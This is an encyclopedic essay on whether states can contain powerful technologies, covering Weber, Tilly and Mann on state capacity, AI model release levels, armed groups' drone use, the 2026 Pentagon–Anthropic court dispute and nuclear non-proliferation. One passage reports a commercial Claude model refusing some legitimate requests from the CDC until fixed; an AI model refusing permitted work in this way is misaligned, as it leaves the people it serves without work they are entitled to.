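# Can states contain powerful technologies? State capacity, the monopoly on force, and the choice between openness and closure

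## What do monopoly on force, state capacity and containment mean?

Governments forbid some technologies, license others and leave most alone. In most countries anyone may buy a printing press, a pharmacist needs a licence to dispense strong drugs, and no private person may own a nuclear weapon. To ask whether states can contain powerful technologies is to ask how well such restrictions work, what a government must be able to do before it can enforce them, and what freedoms and benefits people lose under them. Political scientists have long studied how states enforce their decisions, mostly without technology in mind. The spread of capable artificial intelligence (AI) has connected their work to a newer literature on who should have access to AI models.

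The *monopoly on force* is a state's successful claim that only it, or those it authorises, may legitimately use violence in its territory. *State capacity* is a government's ability to carry out its decisions, which includes collecting taxes, gathering information, enforcing law and delivering public services. *Containment* means keeping a technology's spread, uses or harms within limits that a society has set. A state may face no armed rival at home and still collect taxes badly, and a capable state may not want to contain any technology.

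### The monopoly on force

The standard definition of a state comes from the German sociologist Max Weber's lecture *Politics as a Vocation* (1919), which describes a modern state as a community that "(successfully) claims the monopoly of the legitimate use of physical force" within a given territory. Weber defined political associations by their means, physical force, rather than their purposes, because they have at some time taken up almost every task and no task has always belonged to them alone. He considered force specific to the state, but neither its normal nor its only instrument.

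The word "successfully" makes statehood a matter of fact. A government in exile may claim the right to police its homeland, but it is not a state in Weber's sense if nobody there obeys it. Success need not be complete. A state keeps its monopoly despite murders as long as its police and courts treat the killers as criminals and usually prevail.

By "legitimate" Weber meant "considered to be legitimate", so even a cruel government is legitimate if people believe it is. He listed three grounds for the belief: custom, devotion to an extraordinary leader, and trust in rules that officials have properly made. Other people, such as security guards or those acting in self-defence, may lawfully use force only as far as the state permits. A state can therefore have the monopoly even if its citizens own millions of rifles, because the monopoly is on deciding who may use force, not on owning weapons.

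A state's monopoly on force stops at its borders. If one state outlaws a line of research, a laboratory in another country may continue it. Governments that want to hold back a technology therefore often turn to treaties or to export controls (rules requiring a government licence before goods, software or knowledge pass to foreign persons).

### How rulers gained it

Weber described the monopoly as the result of a long expropriation. A feudal vassal brought his own equipment and provisions to war, whereas a modern official owns neither the money he pays out nor the weapons he controls. In *War Making and State Making as Organized Crime*, the American sociologist Charles Tilly (1985) traced that change in western Europe and compared it to a protection racket, in which a strongman creates a danger and then charges for relief from it. In an example he took from the historian Frederic Lane, a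 prince who can hold off foreign enemies and keep his subjects in line for 50 million pounds, but who collects 75 million in taxes for the purpose, keeps 25 million as tribute.

At first little separated a king's men from outlaws. Kings commissioned privateers and hired bandits, and the soldiers they dismissed went back to robbery. No king could fight a war without the private armies of his great lords, who were also his most likely rivals, so rulers set about disarming the lords. The Tudors in England broke up the lords' bands of armed retainers, razed their fortresses, curbed their use of violence to settle disputes and discouraged their tenants from joining in. In France, Louis XIII and his minister Richelieu began destroying the castles of rebel lords in the 1620s and condemned duelling and private armies. By the end of that decade Richelieu was declaring a royal monopoly of force, though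 by Tilly's account it took another half-century to become effective.

War also cost money. In 1522 Francis I of France borrowed 200,000 francs from the merchants of Paris at 12.5 percent. The royal debt reached 300 million francs by 1595 and about 3 billion by 1715, equal to some eighteen years of revenue. To service such debts, rulers needed tax collectors, account keepers and courts, which remained after the wars ended. Taxes seldom fell back to their old level. Subjects who resisted hard enough won concessions, including guarantees of rights, representative assemblies and courts of appeal, so the rulers who gained the monopoly on force often had to accept limits on it.

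Weapons technology played a part in this, but its importance is in dispute. The economic historian Richard Bean argued that better cannon in the fifteenth century doomed small castles and so favoured large states. Tilly objected to the timing, because builders soon designed forts that could withstand cannon, and artillery sieges of fortified cities became the norm only in the following two centuries. He granted that the new forts were expensive, which helped states with more revenue. Some present-day writers fear that technology may instead weaken the state's monopoly on force. In *Eroding Sovereignty in the Age of "War as a Service"*, Barrett-Taylor and Ford (2025) argue that the monopoly becomes conditional when armies rent their computing and AI from private firms.

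Tilly admitted that his essay contained "no evidence worthy of the name". Later statistical work gives his argument some support. The economist Colin O'Reilly and a co-author built an index of state capacity and found that a history of warfare predicts it, according to the abstract reprinted in *An index for state capacity* (2022) on the economics blog Marginal Revolution. This is a correlation across countries, and Tilly warned against using Europe's past to predict the future of poorer states.

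### State capacity

Richelieu's half-century was the time between announcing a rule and enforcing it. In *The autonomous power of the state*, the sociologist Michael Mann (1984) named the two abilities involved. *Despotic power* is the range of things rulers can do without routine negotiation with groups outside the state. *Infrastructural power* is the state's capacity to reach into society and carry out its decisions across the whole territory. Mann's example is a Red Queen who can shout "off with his head" and have it done if the victim is at hand, while anyone out of her sight is fairly safe. Leaders of a modern democracy have no such right, but the state can tax wages at source and find almost anyone within a day.

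The two powers vary independently, which gives four kinds of state.

| | Low infrastructural power | High infrastructural power |
|---|---|---|
| **Low despotic power** | Feudal: medieval European kingdoms | Bureaucratic: capitalist democracies |
| **High despotic power** | Imperial: Rome, ancient Egypt | Authoritarian: Nazi Germany, the Soviet Union |

Mann thought that infrastructural power had grown throughout history while despotic power had risen and fallen. He also suspected a trade-off between them, since neither Nazi Germany nor the Soviet Union mobilised its society for the Second World War as fully as Britain did. Whether a rule controlling technology works depends on infrastructural power. A dictator can ban a device in an afternoon, but getting people in a distant province to give it up takes inspectors, records and roads. Mann cautioned that the techniques that extend a state's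 reach, such as literacy and fast communication, are also available to everyone else, so they do not automatically favour the government. He also warned that the more a state can do, the more likely it is to act despotically towards individuals and small minorities.

State capacity is harder to measure than to define. Brambor and colleagues describe in *The Lay of the Land* how the political scientist Hillel Soifer inferred it from results. He took low violent crime and little spending on private security as signs of coercive capacity, vaccination rates as a sign of administrative capacity, and the share of people in formal jobs as a sign of the capacity to tax. But a government with a low vaccination rate may be unable to vaccinate more people, or it may have chosen to spend its money elsewhere.

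Hanson and Sigman (2021), in *Leviathan's Latent Dimensions*, tried to measure what a state is able to do separately from what it chooses to do. They leave out despotic power, which they treat as a feature of the political regime, and divide capacity into three parts. *Extractive* capacity is the ability to raise revenue. *Coercive* capacity is the ability to keep order, defend borders and enforce the law. *Administrative* capacity is the ability to develop policy, run services and regulate business, which takes competent officials and good records. They gathered 21 indicators for 1960 to 2015. Some are counts, such as soldiers per thousand people or the frequency of censuses. Others are expert ratings, including one of the monopoly on force, so Weber's criterion is only one of the 21 indicators. The mix of taxes is also informative, because an income tax requires far more record keeping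 than a duty on goods at a port.

Their model treats capacity as a hidden quantity that affects every indicator:

x = c + λy + ε

Here x is the observed value of one indicator for a country in a given year, y is that country's unobserved capacity that year, λ is the strength of the link between the two, c is a constant and ε is error. With many indicators for each country and year, a statistical simulation can estimate y. Hanson and Sigman also tested versions of the model with two or three unobserved quantities, to see whether extraction, coercion and administration would separate, but only the version with one gave stable results. States that do one of these things well tend to do the others well, so Hanson and Sigman publish a single score.

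The score tracks the quality of a country's statistical services (a correlation of 0.83) and bureaucracy (0.81) more closely than the monopoly on force (0.74). It has almost no correlation with the number of police officers per head (0.03). Hanson and Sigman suggest that weak or embattled rulers recruit more men, and that organisation and equipment matter more than headcount, though they allow that their measure may miss something here. As one check, they used an experiment in which other researchers posted ten letters to false addresses in each of 159 countries and recorded which came back and when. Allowing for national income, a country one point higher on the capacity scale returned about 21 percentage points more of the letters, and did so about 69 days sooner. The score is fairly close to a measure of wealth (a correlation of 0.79 with the logarithm of income per head). It is also limited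 as a guide to the present, because the version described on the Quality of Government project's data page, *Hanson & Sigman State Capacity Index*, still stopped at 2015 when the project downloaded it in November 2025.

A single score can also hide the fact that a state is strong in some ways and weak in others. Tilly's example is Spain, which made war with relatively little effort to extract resources from its population, and whose army came to play a large and independent part in politics. Before the twentieth century such imbalances were limited because rulers had to pay for their own soldiers. Later the United States and the Soviet Union armed their clients, so a government could have modern weapons without developing the ability to tax. Such a government may have the force to raid a laboratory but no register of where the laboratories are.

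### Containment and its four targets

Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, proposes "containment", broadly defined, as his answer to the risks of AI and synthetic biology. In *Technology's unintended consequences require a "containment" solution. But how?* (2023), he defined it as the ability to control, limit and if necessary close down a technology at any stage of its development or deployment. In *Containment for AI* (2024), he added that it covers both a technology's spread and its bad effects, and that he did not mean the Cold War policy towards the Soviet Union.

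This definition is so broad that it is hard to say whether containment has succeeded. Suleyman doubts that anyone has ever truly contained nuclear weapons, citing the thousands of warheads in service, the new states that want them and a long record of accidents. He also notes that no country has used one in war since 1945. Both observations are correct, but they concern different targets for containment. The causal chain in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) helps separate these targets, since a government can intervene at each stage. Somebody develops a capability, it becomes available to users, one of them uses it dangerously, an initial harm follows, and the harm has wider effects.

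| Target | What the government attempts | Typical means |
|---|---|---|
| Invention | To stop anyone developing the technology | Secrecy about the underlying science; bans on research |
| Possession | To keep it from people without approval | Licensing, inspection, seizure, state ownership |
| Use | To allow possession but forbid certain acts | Conditions on licences, monitoring, punishment |
| Harm | To reduce the damage from misuse that still occurs | Public protection, such as vaccines, stronger computer security and emergency services |

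These means place different demands on the state. Secrecy costs little but fails once somebody else makes the same discovery. Officials use licensing to learn who holds the technology and inspection to check whether licence holders are telling the truth; both require administrative capacity. Seizure requires coercion. Punishment comes after the event and deters only people who fear it. Under state ownership, the government keeps the technology for itself, so it has no private owners to monitor, but this leaves open who will monitor the government. Public protection is expensive, so it depends on the power to tax, but it does not require anyone to identify the attacker beforehand.

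Governments have further ways to put pressure on companies. *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox* (Singh and Reuel, 2025) lists compulsory audits, fines, antitrust suits, export controls and the threat to cut an AI firm off from the electricity grid. The last relies on a *chokepoint*, a scarce input or small group of suppliers that everyone who wants the technology must depend on.

States face a dilemma over how early to intervene against misuse. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (2023) calls early restrictions a blunt tool because they fall on every user, harmless or not, while a court that acts after a crime knows what the accused did. This is why law enforcement mostly relies on finding and punishing offenders. The case for acting early depends on the size of the harm, since a thief can repay money but punishment cannot undo an epidemic. The treaties on chemical and biological weapons therefore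 govern development and possession as well as use.

### Openness and closure

*Openness* means letting anyone obtain, study, use and change a technology. *Closure* means letting only the state, or actors it approves, know about, possess or use it. Most real arrangements lie somewhere between. In *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), Irene Solaiman described six levels of access to AI models. At the most closed level, only the developer can use the model. The next three are gradual or staged release, hosted access, and access through the cloud or a programming interface, where outsiders send requests to a model that stays on somebody else's computers. At the fifth level, outsiders can download the model, and at the most open level, the developer publishes everything. Solaiman saw a tension at every level between concentrating power and mitigating risk.

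The largest step towards openness is making a model downloadable. As long as a model stays on the developer's machines, the developer can set rules, monitor users and withdraw access. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) summarises this arrangement, called *structured access*, and proposes that regulators, rather than companies, should decide who gets which level of access. Once a developer has published a model's weights, the numbers that training produced, it cannot recall the copies. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) distinguishes these open-weight models from models whose code and training data are also public. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the record of a meeting at Columbia University, describes approaches that grade each component separately, since having the data does not give anyone the code.

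A company that keeps its model private for commercial reasons makes it less accessible, but this is not yet closure by the state. The government may know as little about the model as the public does.

The openness of a technology is also distinct from the openness of a society, which is how freely people can speak, organise, keep their affairs private and remove their rulers. The two are easily confused. Bhaskar and Suleyman, in *The Coming Wave*, ask for a balance between openness and closure, with a catastrophe from runaway development at one extreme and a surveillance state at the other. The first is a danger of an open technology, while the second is a closed society. Democracies outlaw private stocks of nerve gas and remain open societies, and a police state may let its citizens trade freely in any machine that does not threaten it. Enforcement connects the two kinds of openness. Inspectors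 who need to watch a few large factories can leave the rest of the population alone. If the dangerous thing fits on a laptop, they have to watch people, which makes it harder to keep the state strong enough to enforce its rules but still restrained by its citizens.

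## How can a powerful technology threaten the state's monopoly on force?

A technology can threaten the state's monopoly on force by spreading so widely that many people gain the means to attack or resist the state. It can also threaten that monopoly while held by a single company, if it is so powerful that the government comes to depend on it or fear it. Writers have discussed the spread of weapons for generations. The question of private companies holding such technology reached US courts in 2026, after the Department of Defense blacklisted the AI company Anthropic.

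### Cheap weapons and expensive weapons

In October 1945, the English writer George Orwell argued in *You and the Atom Bomb* that how hard the new weapon was to make would decide who held power. Despotism tends to prevail when the dominant weapon is expensive or hard to make, he wrote, but when it is cheap and simple "the common people have a chance". He called tanks, battleships and bombers tyrannical weapons, and rifles, muskets, longbows and hand grenades democratic ones. He thought the musket made the American and French revolutions possible because it worked fairly well and almost any country could produce it. The later breech-loading rifle was more complex, but Boers, Bulgars and Moroccans could still get hold of it and fight for independence. After that, he believed, every military advance had favoured the state over the individual.

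Before Hiroshima, people imagined that a lone lunatic in a laboratory might blow up civilisation. Orwell gathered from President Truman's remarks that only three or four countries had the industry to build an atomic bomb. He therefore expected two or three super-states to tacitly agree not to bomb one another, live in a permanent "cold war" and rule everybody else. He thought a bomb as cheap as a bicycle or an alarm clock might have brought back barbarism, or might have ended national sovereignty and the centralised police state.

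As Orwell predicted, the nuclear powers have never used the bomb on one another. But he also thought the outlook for subject peoples had become more hopeless, and within thirty years most European colonies were independent. The United States, Britain and France also remained democracies after building the most expensive weapons in history. Orwell's rule that a simple weapon helps the weak holds only "so long as there is no answer to it", and whether a government finds an answer depends on its organisation as well as on the weapon's price.

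The American historian Carroll Quigley developed a longer version of this argument in *Tragedy and Hope* (1966) and in *Weapons Systems and Political Stability*, an unfinished history published posthumously in 1983. He distinguished specialist weapons, which are expensive and require long training, from amateur weapons, which ordinary people can afford and quickly learn to use. A minority with specialist weapons, such as medieval knights, can force the majority to obey. With amateur weapons, strength depends roughly on numbers, so an outvoted minority has good reason to give way. In the nineteenth century a private citizen could buy a gun about as good as a soldier's, and Quigley connected this with the rise of citizen armies and democratic government. He also thought that political units tend to be smaller when defence has the advantage over attack, because a lord in a strong castle can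 ignore the king. Tilly disputed a similar claim about cannon and castles.

Both writers explain large political changes by a single cause, although literacy, wealth and religion were also changing. In *Power to the People* (2020), Audrey Kurth Cronin, an American scholar of terrorism, examines who controls military innovation. In a closed period, governments pay for the important inventions and control them, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with nuclear weapons. In an open period, inventions reach the public through ordinary commerce, and anyone can adapt them.

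Cronin concludes that violent groups favour weapons that are cheap, simple, portable and easy to obtain, and seldom pick the most advanced ones available. One of her main cases is dynamite, which Alfred Nobel patented in 1867 and sold for mining and construction. In February 1880 a Russian revolutionary working as a carpenter in the Winter Palace set off dynamite below the tsar's dining room and killed eleven people. Irish republicans also used it to bomb British cities that decade. Her other main case, the AK-47 rifle, began in a closed system. The Soviet army adopted it in 1949, and Moscow then let allies manufacture it and shipped it to movements it supported. The rifle was cheap and sturdy, and recruits could learn to use it quickly.

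Dynamite frightened governments but did not bring one down, and Britain responded in 1883 with a strict explosives law and a new police branch. Movements armed with the AK-47 did come to power, for instance in Mozambique, whose flag shows the rifle. But foreign governments often backed these movements, so the rifle spread partly because states armed their clients.

### Can a technology weaken the state that must control it?

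A technology may also weaken the state without arming anyone. In *The Coming Wave*, Bhaskar and Suleyman describe a "grand bargain" in which citizens accept that the state concentrates power, including the use of force, and expect peace, prosperity and effective checks on that power in return. If new technologies make attacks cheap to carry out, the state protects people less well, and if it responds with constant surveillance, it breaks its promise to limit its power. Either failure gives citizens less reason to obey the state.

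Drawing on Suleyman's book, Gardels argues in *Containing AI In Open Societies* that the technologies open societies need to control also erode the legitimacy of any authority that might control them. His own evidence is the internet, where information passes between private spaces without creating a public forum in which voters could agree on rules. He concludes that democracies must repair their institutions before they can do anything else about AI, whereas Suleyman asks for stronger states and for technical measures such as audits and chokepoints. The claim that these technologies erode legitimacy is plausible but hard to test, because trust in government can also fall for other reasons, such as scandals and economic crises.

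The economist Samuel Hammond gives a more detailed mechanism in *AI and Leviathan* (2023), a series of essays for the Foundation for American Innovation, an American think tank. He asks readers to imagine that everyone suddenly has cheap glasses that see through walls and clothing. People might spot a friend's tumour early, but nobody would have any privacy. A voluntary agreement to leave the glasses at home would collapse, because each person gains by wearing them whatever the others do. Society could accept nudity, or people could wear lead underwear and shield their walls. Otherwise the government would have to inspect everyone's glasses and punish violators. Hammond calls the glasses barely a metaphor, since AI can already work out how people are positioned in a room from the way their bodies disturb WiFi signals.

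Hammond compares AI to the printing press. In England in the 1640s, controls on the press collapsed, religious dissenters used print to find one another, and civil war followed. Hammond expects widely available AI to be "at least as destabilizing as the printing press". The comparison only partly fits, because the press was already two centuries old when the war began. Parliament was also already contesting the Crown's authority when the controls failed, so the surge in printing was partly a result of the crisis. Hammond also says that the upheavals of the printing age ended in stronger nation-states.

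Hammond most fears that private organisations will adopt AI faster than governments do. Constitutional rights also restrain the police far more than they restrain a landlord or an employer. People who want protection from AI-enabled crime may therefore move into privately run places that can search visitors and exclude them, as airports do. Hammond finds a small precedent in ride-hailing apps. In New York, taxis' share of trips fell from about 90 percent to about 10 percent in five years, and company rating systems took over much of the work of a public commission.

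Hammond also cites a study in which technology strengthened the state. The economists Nicola Mastrorocco and Edoardo Teso found that the American federal bureaucracy grew between 1817 and 1905 as railways and the telegraph made distant officials easier to monitor. Hammond accepts that AI could likewise help regulators see much more clearly what is happening in society. Whether it strengthens or weakens the state depends on who uses it first, and he expects liberal governments to be slow to adopt it.

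### What armed groups have done with small drones

Small drones are a good test of these arguments because anyone can buy a hobby quadcopter that will carry a grenade, and armed groups have flown them against armies for a decade. The New Atlantis' *A Shakeup Is Coming for the Nation-State* predicts that cheap AI-guided drones will let small groups strike distant infrastructure, and that the state's monopoly on force will begin to collapse. But its two main examples are state operations. In June 2025, Ukraine smuggled drones into Russia on cargo trucks and hit bombers as far away as Siberia, and Israel launched explosive quadcopters from inside Iran against radar and missile sites. Both operations relied on planning and intelligence that few armed groups can match.

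Non-state groups have a more mixed record. In October 2016 a booby-trapped Islamic State drone killed two Kurdish fighters in northern Iraq, and the group was soon dropping grenades from quadcopters around Mosul. Raymond Thomas, the general then in charge of US special operations, later described a day when some 70 drones nearly halted the Iraqi advance. Iraq still regained the city in July 2017. On 7 October 2023 Hamas used drones to disable remotely operated guns and observation posts on the Gaza border before its fighters crossed. Israel lost control of several border communities and took days to recover them.

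Rebels in Myanmar held their gains for longer. An alliance of ethnic armies began an offensive in October 2023. They bombed outposts with commercial drones and captured much of northern Shan State, including the city of Lashio and the military's regional headquarters there. The military then acquired many drones and jamming devices of its own. It regained Lashio in April 2025, after China pressured the rebels, and retook other towns later that year.

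Syria is the only case in which a government fell. Hayat Tahrir al-Sham, the Islamist group that led the offensive against Bashar al-Assad in late 2024, had its own drone unit, which helped. But much of Assad's army gave up without a serious fight, his Russian and Iranian protectors were busy elsewhere, and the group was already close to being a state, having governed a province for years.

Drones have also made it more dangerous for police and soldiers to enter areas that criminal groups dominate. Mexico's army acknowledged in August 2024 that bombs dropped from cartel drones had killed some of its soldiers. A year later, an attack that the Colombian government blamed on a drone brought down a police helicopter and killed thirteen officers. Neither country has lost a province this way, but a state can lose its monopoly on force in a valley or a suburb while its borders stay the same.

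States have lost territory for long only where they were already weak and the attackers had enough fighters to occupy it. A drone can destroy a police post but cannot collect taxes or settle disputes there. Capable armies also copy the weapon and develop defences against it, which is the "answer" that Orwell's rule allows for. These limits are less reassuring for weapons that do far more damage than a grenade. In an essay republished by Asia Times, the economics writer Noah Smith imagines an angry teenager who tells an AI agent to design a deadly virus and order a sample from a laboratory. The difficulty of holding territory would not stop the teenager, who would have no wish to govern.

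### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

American intelligence and defence agencies began using Anthropic's AI model, Claude, in 2024. The company's contract terms allowed them to use it for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these limits and could not directly see how the military used the model. The Department of Defense gave the company a top-secret facility clearance and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million.

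That autumn the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". The company gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing and that AI enables forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. On 24 February 2026 Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic that its concerns were understandable, but that no vendor would hold a veto over the department. He gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions.

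Amodei refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that nobody doing business with the military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic" (quoted in Venable's *Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Declaration Raises Federal Contractor Concerns*, 2026). Nvidia, Microsoft and Google could have had to drop the company, and Smith thought strict enforcement might put it out of business. The department relied on two statutes, so on 9 March Anthropic sued in two courts.

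In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. The government had by then backed away from its claim that the company could access Claude after deployment, and it conceded that the technology was no riskier than any other opaque AI model. Its remaining justification was that it distrusted Anthropic because of the company's criticism in the press. Lin held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against speech and penalised the company without a fair process. She also found that Anthropic did not meet the statute's definition of a supply-chain risk.

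The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, reached the opposite result under the other statute on 25 September, by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains how both rulings can stand. The law in the California case concerns sabotage by an "adversary", while the law in the Washington case covers manipulation by "any person", so the government did not have to show hostile intent. For the majority, the question depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) adds that the majority thought it was enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson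 dissented, arguing that the statute does not cover the risk from a supplier that openly tells the government about its restrictions and then enforces them, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

The department may therefore remove Claude from its own systems and keep it out of defence contracts, while Lin's injunction still blocks the broader ban on dealing with Anthropic. The company asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the administration urged the court on 18 November to refuse. Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three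 major cases since 2018.

### Can a state tolerate a private holder?

Smith disliked Hegseth's methods but concluded that the state had to prevail. His argument, which draws on the technology analyst Ben Thompson, can be set out in five premises:

1. A state needs a monopoly on force. If a private army could defeat it, it could not make laws or protect anyone.
2. A state therefore cannot let private parties own weapons that would allow them to overpower it, even locally. Americans may own guns, but not a nuclear bomb or a tank with a working main gun.
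3. The most capable AI models will become as powerful as nuclear weapons, as leaders of AI companies themselves expect.
4. A company that keeps full control over such a model in effect owns such a weapon.
5. The company's executives answer to no voters, whereas the president and Congress do.

Thompson concluded that the government will destroy Anthropic or remove Amodei unless the company accepts a subordinate position. Smith likewise thought AI companies could either submit to the state or try to overthrow it.

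The comparison between AI and nuclear weapons is a forecast, and Thompson conceded that current models obviously do not rival the American military. Even if the forecast is right, the monopoly Weber described is on deciding who may use force, so a government can keep it while licensing private companies to hold dangerous technology. Private companies already build America's warplanes and missiles. Smith might call this arrangement submission to the state, but a licensed manufacturer can still decline an order.

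The weakest premise is that control amounts to owning a weapon. Anthropic declined to provide Claude for two purposes and repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. It did not threaten to use Claude against anyone. Hegseth said that he had many other vendors, and the department turned to OpenAI. Such a refusal limits the state only if nobody else can supply something comparable. Smith also moves between predicting that states will try to seize control of powerful AI and saying that companies ought to accept it. The prediction could be correct even if a seizure would be wrong.

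Dean Ball, a policy writer whom Smith quotes at length, replies with an argument about contracts and property rights. He admits that it does not sound right for a private company to set policy for the military. But he argues that two administrations had signed the terms, and that a government that regrets a contract can cancel it. If it threatens to ruin the supplier instead, every investor will learn that property is safe only until the government wants it. A note on the case in the Yale Journal on Regulation likewise contrasts the rarely invoked statute the department used with the ordinary procurement channels through which it could have ended the relationship.

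The government's defenders say that cancelling a contract does not solve the underlying problem. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but argues that the military faces too much uncertainty if a critical supplier reserves control over lawful uses. AI does differ from older weapons in this respect, because a developer's training influences which instructions the model will follow, while a rifle's manufacturer has no say over where a soldier fires it. In 2025 a commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public health agency, until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. Lin saw no sign of malice, but a similar refusal in combat could lead to deaths whatever the developer's motives. That risk is a good reason for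 the military to choose a different model, but it does not justify forbidding every defence contractor to do business with the company.

Another reply, based on the rule of law, is that the state claims a monopoly on *legitimate* force, and in a constitutional state officials must follow the rules that make their power legitimate. Lin objected that the department had punished a critic, though she did not question its right to choose its suppliers. She also doubted that it believed its own accusation, since it kept negotiating with Anthropic after the ban and later discussed work on the company's newer model, Mythos. The ruling in Washington shows how much the protection these rules give depends on the wording of a statute. According to Mondaq, the majority there agreed that the department had skipped mandatory procedures but treated the error as harmless. *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit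 Defense Supply Risk Ban* (Varona, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the court the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands.

The last reply concerns how much power the state should have. Thompson would let Congress and the president decide how AI is used, because voters can remove them. Amodei worried that "all lawful uses" includes anything legislators have not yet thought to forbid, and that mass surveillance could make governments harder to remove. But a company's refusal is a poor substitute for a law, because nobody elected Amodei and the protection ends when a competitor agrees to sell. Someone who shares his concern about surveillance has more reason to ask Congress to prohibit it than to rely on suppliers to refuse.

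### Buying force as a service

Other governments, and the Pentagon before 2026, have chosen this kind of dependence. Barrett-Taylor and Ford contrast it with traditional defence procurement, in which the state specified a weapon, paid for it and owned it. Under what they call "War as a Service", an army subscribes to software that runs on a company's servers. Licences, updates and login checks determine whether the system works, and an outage or an expired domain name can disable it. They consider a platform provider harder to dismiss than a mercenary, because civilian parts of the state, such as tax collection, run on the same infrastructure.

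States can come to depend on military technology that private companies control. In 2022, Ukraine's forces relied on Starlink, the satellite internet service of Elon Musk's company SpaceX, and Musk refused a request to switch on coverage around Crimea for an attack on the Russian fleet. The Pentagon was similarly dependent on Anthropic when it turned against the company. It required Anthropic to keep supplying Claude for up to six months while forbidding other contractors to use it, a contradiction that Anthropic raised in court, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

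A state can hire private force and still meet Weber's definition as long as it can withdraw its permission. Britain let the Hudson's Bay Company govern large parts of North America and raise militias there, and according to The New Atlantis, such arrangements could return in regions that states can no longer secure. Russia paid the Wagner Group to fight in Ukraine until June 2023, when Wagner's troops occupied a military headquarters in Rostov-on-Don and drove towards Moscow. The mutiny ended within a day, and the state then broke up Wagner. Anthropic had no troops, and the Pentagon could plan to stop using Claude by the end of September 2026 because other American companies sold comparable models. A government that rents its military AI from a single supplier, especially a foreign one, has no such alternative.

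## Which technologies have states held back, and by what means?

Orwell expected only a few countries to have the atomic bomb, because only a few had the industry to build one. But in March 1963 President John F. Kennedy warned of a world with 15 or 20 nuclear powers by the 1970s, according to the National Security Archive (2025). Today there are nine: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) estimates in *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) that they hold 12,187 warheads. There are fewer nuclear powers than Kennedy feared partly because the explosive material is hard to make, and increasingly because of politics.

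### Why fissile material is the bottleneck

A nuclear bomb needs fissile material, whose atoms can sustain a very fast chain reaction. In practice this is plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 percent of the useful isotope, uranium-235, and bomb designers want around 90 percent. Because the other isotope behaves almost identically in chemical reactions and is little more than 1 percent heavier, most enrichment plants spin uranium gas in centrifuges, which push the heavier atoms towards the wall. Each centrifuge separates the isotopes only slightly, so engineers connect hundreds or thousands in series. Plutonium hardly exists in nature, so a reactor has to produce it from uranium, and a second plant then has to extract it from intensely radioactive fuel.

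The United States spent more than 80 percent of its wartime bomb budget on the two sites that made fissile material, and about 4 percent on Los Alamos, where scientists designed the weapons. In spring 1964, to test how hard the design was, the Livermore weapons laboratory in California asked two physicists with new doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, to design a bomb from public sources alone. Robert Selden joined them in 1965, and Pipkorn left in 1966. The project was called the Nth Country Experiment, after the unknown "Nth" country that might build a bomb next.

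The physicists could use the laboratory's computers and ask support staff to run experiments, but only with openly published techniques. They communicated with their supervisors in writing, so that the supervisors' reactions could not give anything away. They chose a plutonium design over the simpler uranium one, partly because plutonium was a more interesting problem. Reviewers pointed out that a real government might care more about quick results. By December 1966, after about three person-years of work, they had a design detailed enough for a machine shop to build. It was too big for a missile but would have fitted in a plane or a truck. James Frank, a veteran weapons designer who edited the report, later told them the bomb would have exploded with roughly the force of the Hiroshima bomb.

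The report caused a stir when the government declassified it in 2003. Wellerstein (2012), in *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)*, summarised its message as essentially no secrets remaining in bomb design. However, nobody built the device, and the rules left out the problems of manufacturing it. Frank also doubted that just any three physicists would have succeeded, since these ranked in the top quarter of American physics PhDs. The report's own cost estimate shows that the main obstacle was producing plutonium, which takes a reactor that is much harder for a government to hide than three physicists. To produce 50 kilograms, the imaginary country needed a 200-megawatt reactor and processing plants costing about $60 million at 1960s prices, plus $10 million a year for fuel and several hundred staff.

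### How inspections, supplier controls, guarantees and coercion fit together

In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international authority would have controlled the most dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union rejected it. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports that one lesson researchers have drawn is that rivals will not think a plan fair if it locks in one country's lead. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 did favour the five countries that already had the bomb, but in exchange for agreeing not to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept inspections, the others got access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise that the five would work towards disarmament. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

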